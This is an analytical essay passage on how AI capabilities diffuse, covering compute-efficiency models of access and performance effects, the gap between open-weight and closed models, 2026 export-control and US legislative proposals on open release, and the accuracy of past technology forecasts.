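AI could spread widely while a few developers stay ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapting an argument by Tucker and colleagues about training data. Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year because chips and training methods both improve. Training a model to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Chips were doubling in performance per dollar about every two years, and better methods were halving the computing needed for this task every nine months. Together, these improvements should have cut the cost by a factor of about 160 in four years, from $1,000 to about $6, which is close to what happened.

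Pilz and colleagues write performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. An improvement in either function has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the leaders can go further, which they call the performance effect.

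A small example shows both. Suppose performance rises by one point with every tenfold increase in spending or efficiency:

p = log₁₀(e × i)

Efficiency, e, starts at 1 and rises tenfold every two years, slightly more slowly than in the image example. A leading developer spends $1 billion on each model, a smaller company $10 million, and a university group $100,000.

| Year | Leader | Company | University group |
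|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 8 | 13 | 11 | 9 |

If a model needs nine points to find serious flaws in software, only the leader can train one that can at first. The company can train one in year 4 and the university group in year 8. All three developers can then train such a model, but the leader is still two points ahead of the company and four ahead of the university.

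The lead grows if the leader also raises its spending. If it spends ten times as much every two years, it has 13 points in year 4, a level the company won't reach until year 12. The lead can also vanish if extra performance stops being useful at some level. If that level is 11 points and the leader's spending stays constant, the leader gets there in year 4, the company in year 8 and the university group in year 12, and after that nobody is ahead. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s. Similarly, a faster personal computer soon made little difference to someone typing a letter.

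This example assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop that assumption, because a developer can publish its model's weights so that others can use the model without paying to train it. That is one reason the best open-weight models are a few months behind the closed ones, whereas a low-budget developer in the example would be four years behind.

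Later research supports the access effect more firmly than a lasting lead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that frontier developers increased their training compute nearly 5,000-fold, through both cheaper chips and bigger budgets, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient. On the scale used above, the extra compute adds about 3.7 points and the shared methods 0.9. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so better methods can make up for a much smaller budget. But these differences in method mattered mostly for producing smaller, cheaper models below the frontier, and a company that wanted to stay in front had to keep buying more compute.

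*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), by contrast, finds that the gap in capability between the best model and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over the period studied. In the paper's economic model, a change of that size raises the share of customers who choose something other than a closed model from 19 percent to 39 percent and roughly doubles the competitive pressure on each closed developer. The gap in months hasn't clearly shrunk, so it is too early to say that the lead is disappearing. The capability gap would also look smaller than it was if the best models were already near the maximum score on some tests.

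### Where the comparison with personal computers fails

A personal computer was useful even though much better computers existed. An accountant's spreadsheet didn't get worse when a bank bought a new mainframe. But people also use AI against each other, and then it matters who has the better model. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and lawsuits, where even a small advantage can bring most of the reward.

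Defending software is the most worrying case. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the company that owns it uses a model to find 90 of them and repairs those. An attacker has a weaker model that finds any given flaw 60 percent of the time. If the two models' successes are unrelated, the attacker finds about six of the remaining ten. If the models were swapped, the company would repair 60 flaws and the attacker would find about 36 of the other 40. An attacker may need only one flaw, so a better model doesn't make the company safe unless it finds nearly everything the weaker one can. It might, since models trained on similar data probably find similar flaws, but the company would still have to install the repairs before anyone attacks.

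A lead may help much less in biology. As Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker one. In research, the value of a lead varies more. Two drug companies racing for the same patent both want the best model available, but a historian reading letters that nobody else has studied can use last year's model.

Model weights are also far easier to copy than hardware. Compaq needed engineers to imitate IBM's BIOS and then had to build each machine in a factory. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download the 1,500 gigabytes of a compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro in about three hours and twenty minutes. A new open-weight model can therefore reach everyone who has the chips to run it within days. After that, it can spread only as fast as people buy more chips. The sales history of the personal computer may be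 a reasonable guide to that later spread, but it is a poor guide to the first few days.

Easy copying also makes a release irreversible. IBM could stop selling a computer or change its design, but a developer can't take back weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This gives governments a reason they never had with personal computers to intervene before release.

### Rules on open release

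In the 1970s, an antitrust settlement kept the Bell System out of data processing. The law could affect who supplies AI at least as much, whatever happens to costs.

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and other online services. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. So a Chinese company could serve foreign customers from its own data centers without a license, but might need one to give them a model's weights. That favors centralization in location and ownership, though perhaps only slightly if licenses are easy to get.

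Early signs suggest that Chinese models will be available abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. But AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report from July that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The government can slow down licenses as well as speed them up. Trivium China Podcast observed that month that Beijing was moving to restrict the export of Chinese open models while Washington was moving to restrict their import.

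American policy currently favors open release in one respect. In August the White House showed developers a plan for testing advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing people who knew about the plan, reports that it asks companies to submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt for now, but a big jump in ability could end the exemption. The process is officially voluntary, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls it de facto licensing and notes that the government hadn't published the text by October.

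Congress may replace this plan with something stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release, but most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors also want emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

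These bills, if they cover open-weight models, will probably affect them more than closed ones. A company can switch off a closed model when the government orders it to, but an order that comes after the weights are public is mostly useless. Regulators would therefore have to be stricter before an open release, and a developer unsure of approval might keep its model closed.

The SAFE AI Act could also narrow the leaders' advantage. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities. In Pilz and colleagues' model, such a limit works like a temporary ceiling. The leaders would have to wait while followers caught up, including foreign developers that the American law might not cover.

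Other proposals would encourage open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs.

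The size of the gap will also affect which rules can work. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that if cheap open models come close to the frontier, governments may have to get many developers to comply or enforce rules through the chips themselves. Rules for three or four companies are much easier to enforce, so a government that wants control has some reason to prefer a concentrated industry.

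### What failed forecasts can prove

A list of famous failed predictions can show how an intelligent person might go wrong, but not how often experts do, because it leaves out the correct predictions. People repeat the prediction credited to Watson because it was so wrong, while hardly anyone quotes an engineer who correctly predicted next year's disk prices. If 80 out of 100 experts are right and a book of famous mistakes quotes the ten worst, its readers see ten failures and no successes.

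Measuring how accurate forecasts were requires scoring a complete set that was published before the results were known. One such set is the list of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called "very likely" in 1967. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts both good and timely. The forecasts about computers and communications did best, with about 80 percent correct, even though some of the most famous bad predictions were about computing. Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident overall, but "very likely" was about right for computing.

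But Kahn and Wiener were mostly predicting which inventions would exist, whereas Darwin and Greenberger were predicting how many computers people would want and who would own them, which seems to be harder. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This suggests that a forecast about which companies will benefit deserves less trust than a forecast that small models will improve.

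Wise also found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that knowledge of the particular field wasn't related to it at all. The head of an AI company may know about unreleased models, which should help with forecasts for the next few months, but probably deserves little extra trust on who will control AI in 2040. In Wise's study, predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so it isn't safer to assume that today's leaders will stay ahead.

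*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only two had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and near-term forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Osman's prediction about what a gaming chip will run in late 2027 has both advantages, while an undated prediction that two or three companies will control AI has neither.

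The list of five errors also comes from looking back at failed forecasts, and some people who reasoned the same way were right. Ware extended a cost trend through several changes in technology and correctly predicted small, cheap computers. Moore did much the same with chips. To learn whether extending a cost rule is a warning sign, we would have to check how often successful forecasters did it too. If nine out of ten failed forecasts and nine out of ten successful ones relied on such a rule, finding it in a forecast about AI would not help us predict whether that forecast will fail.
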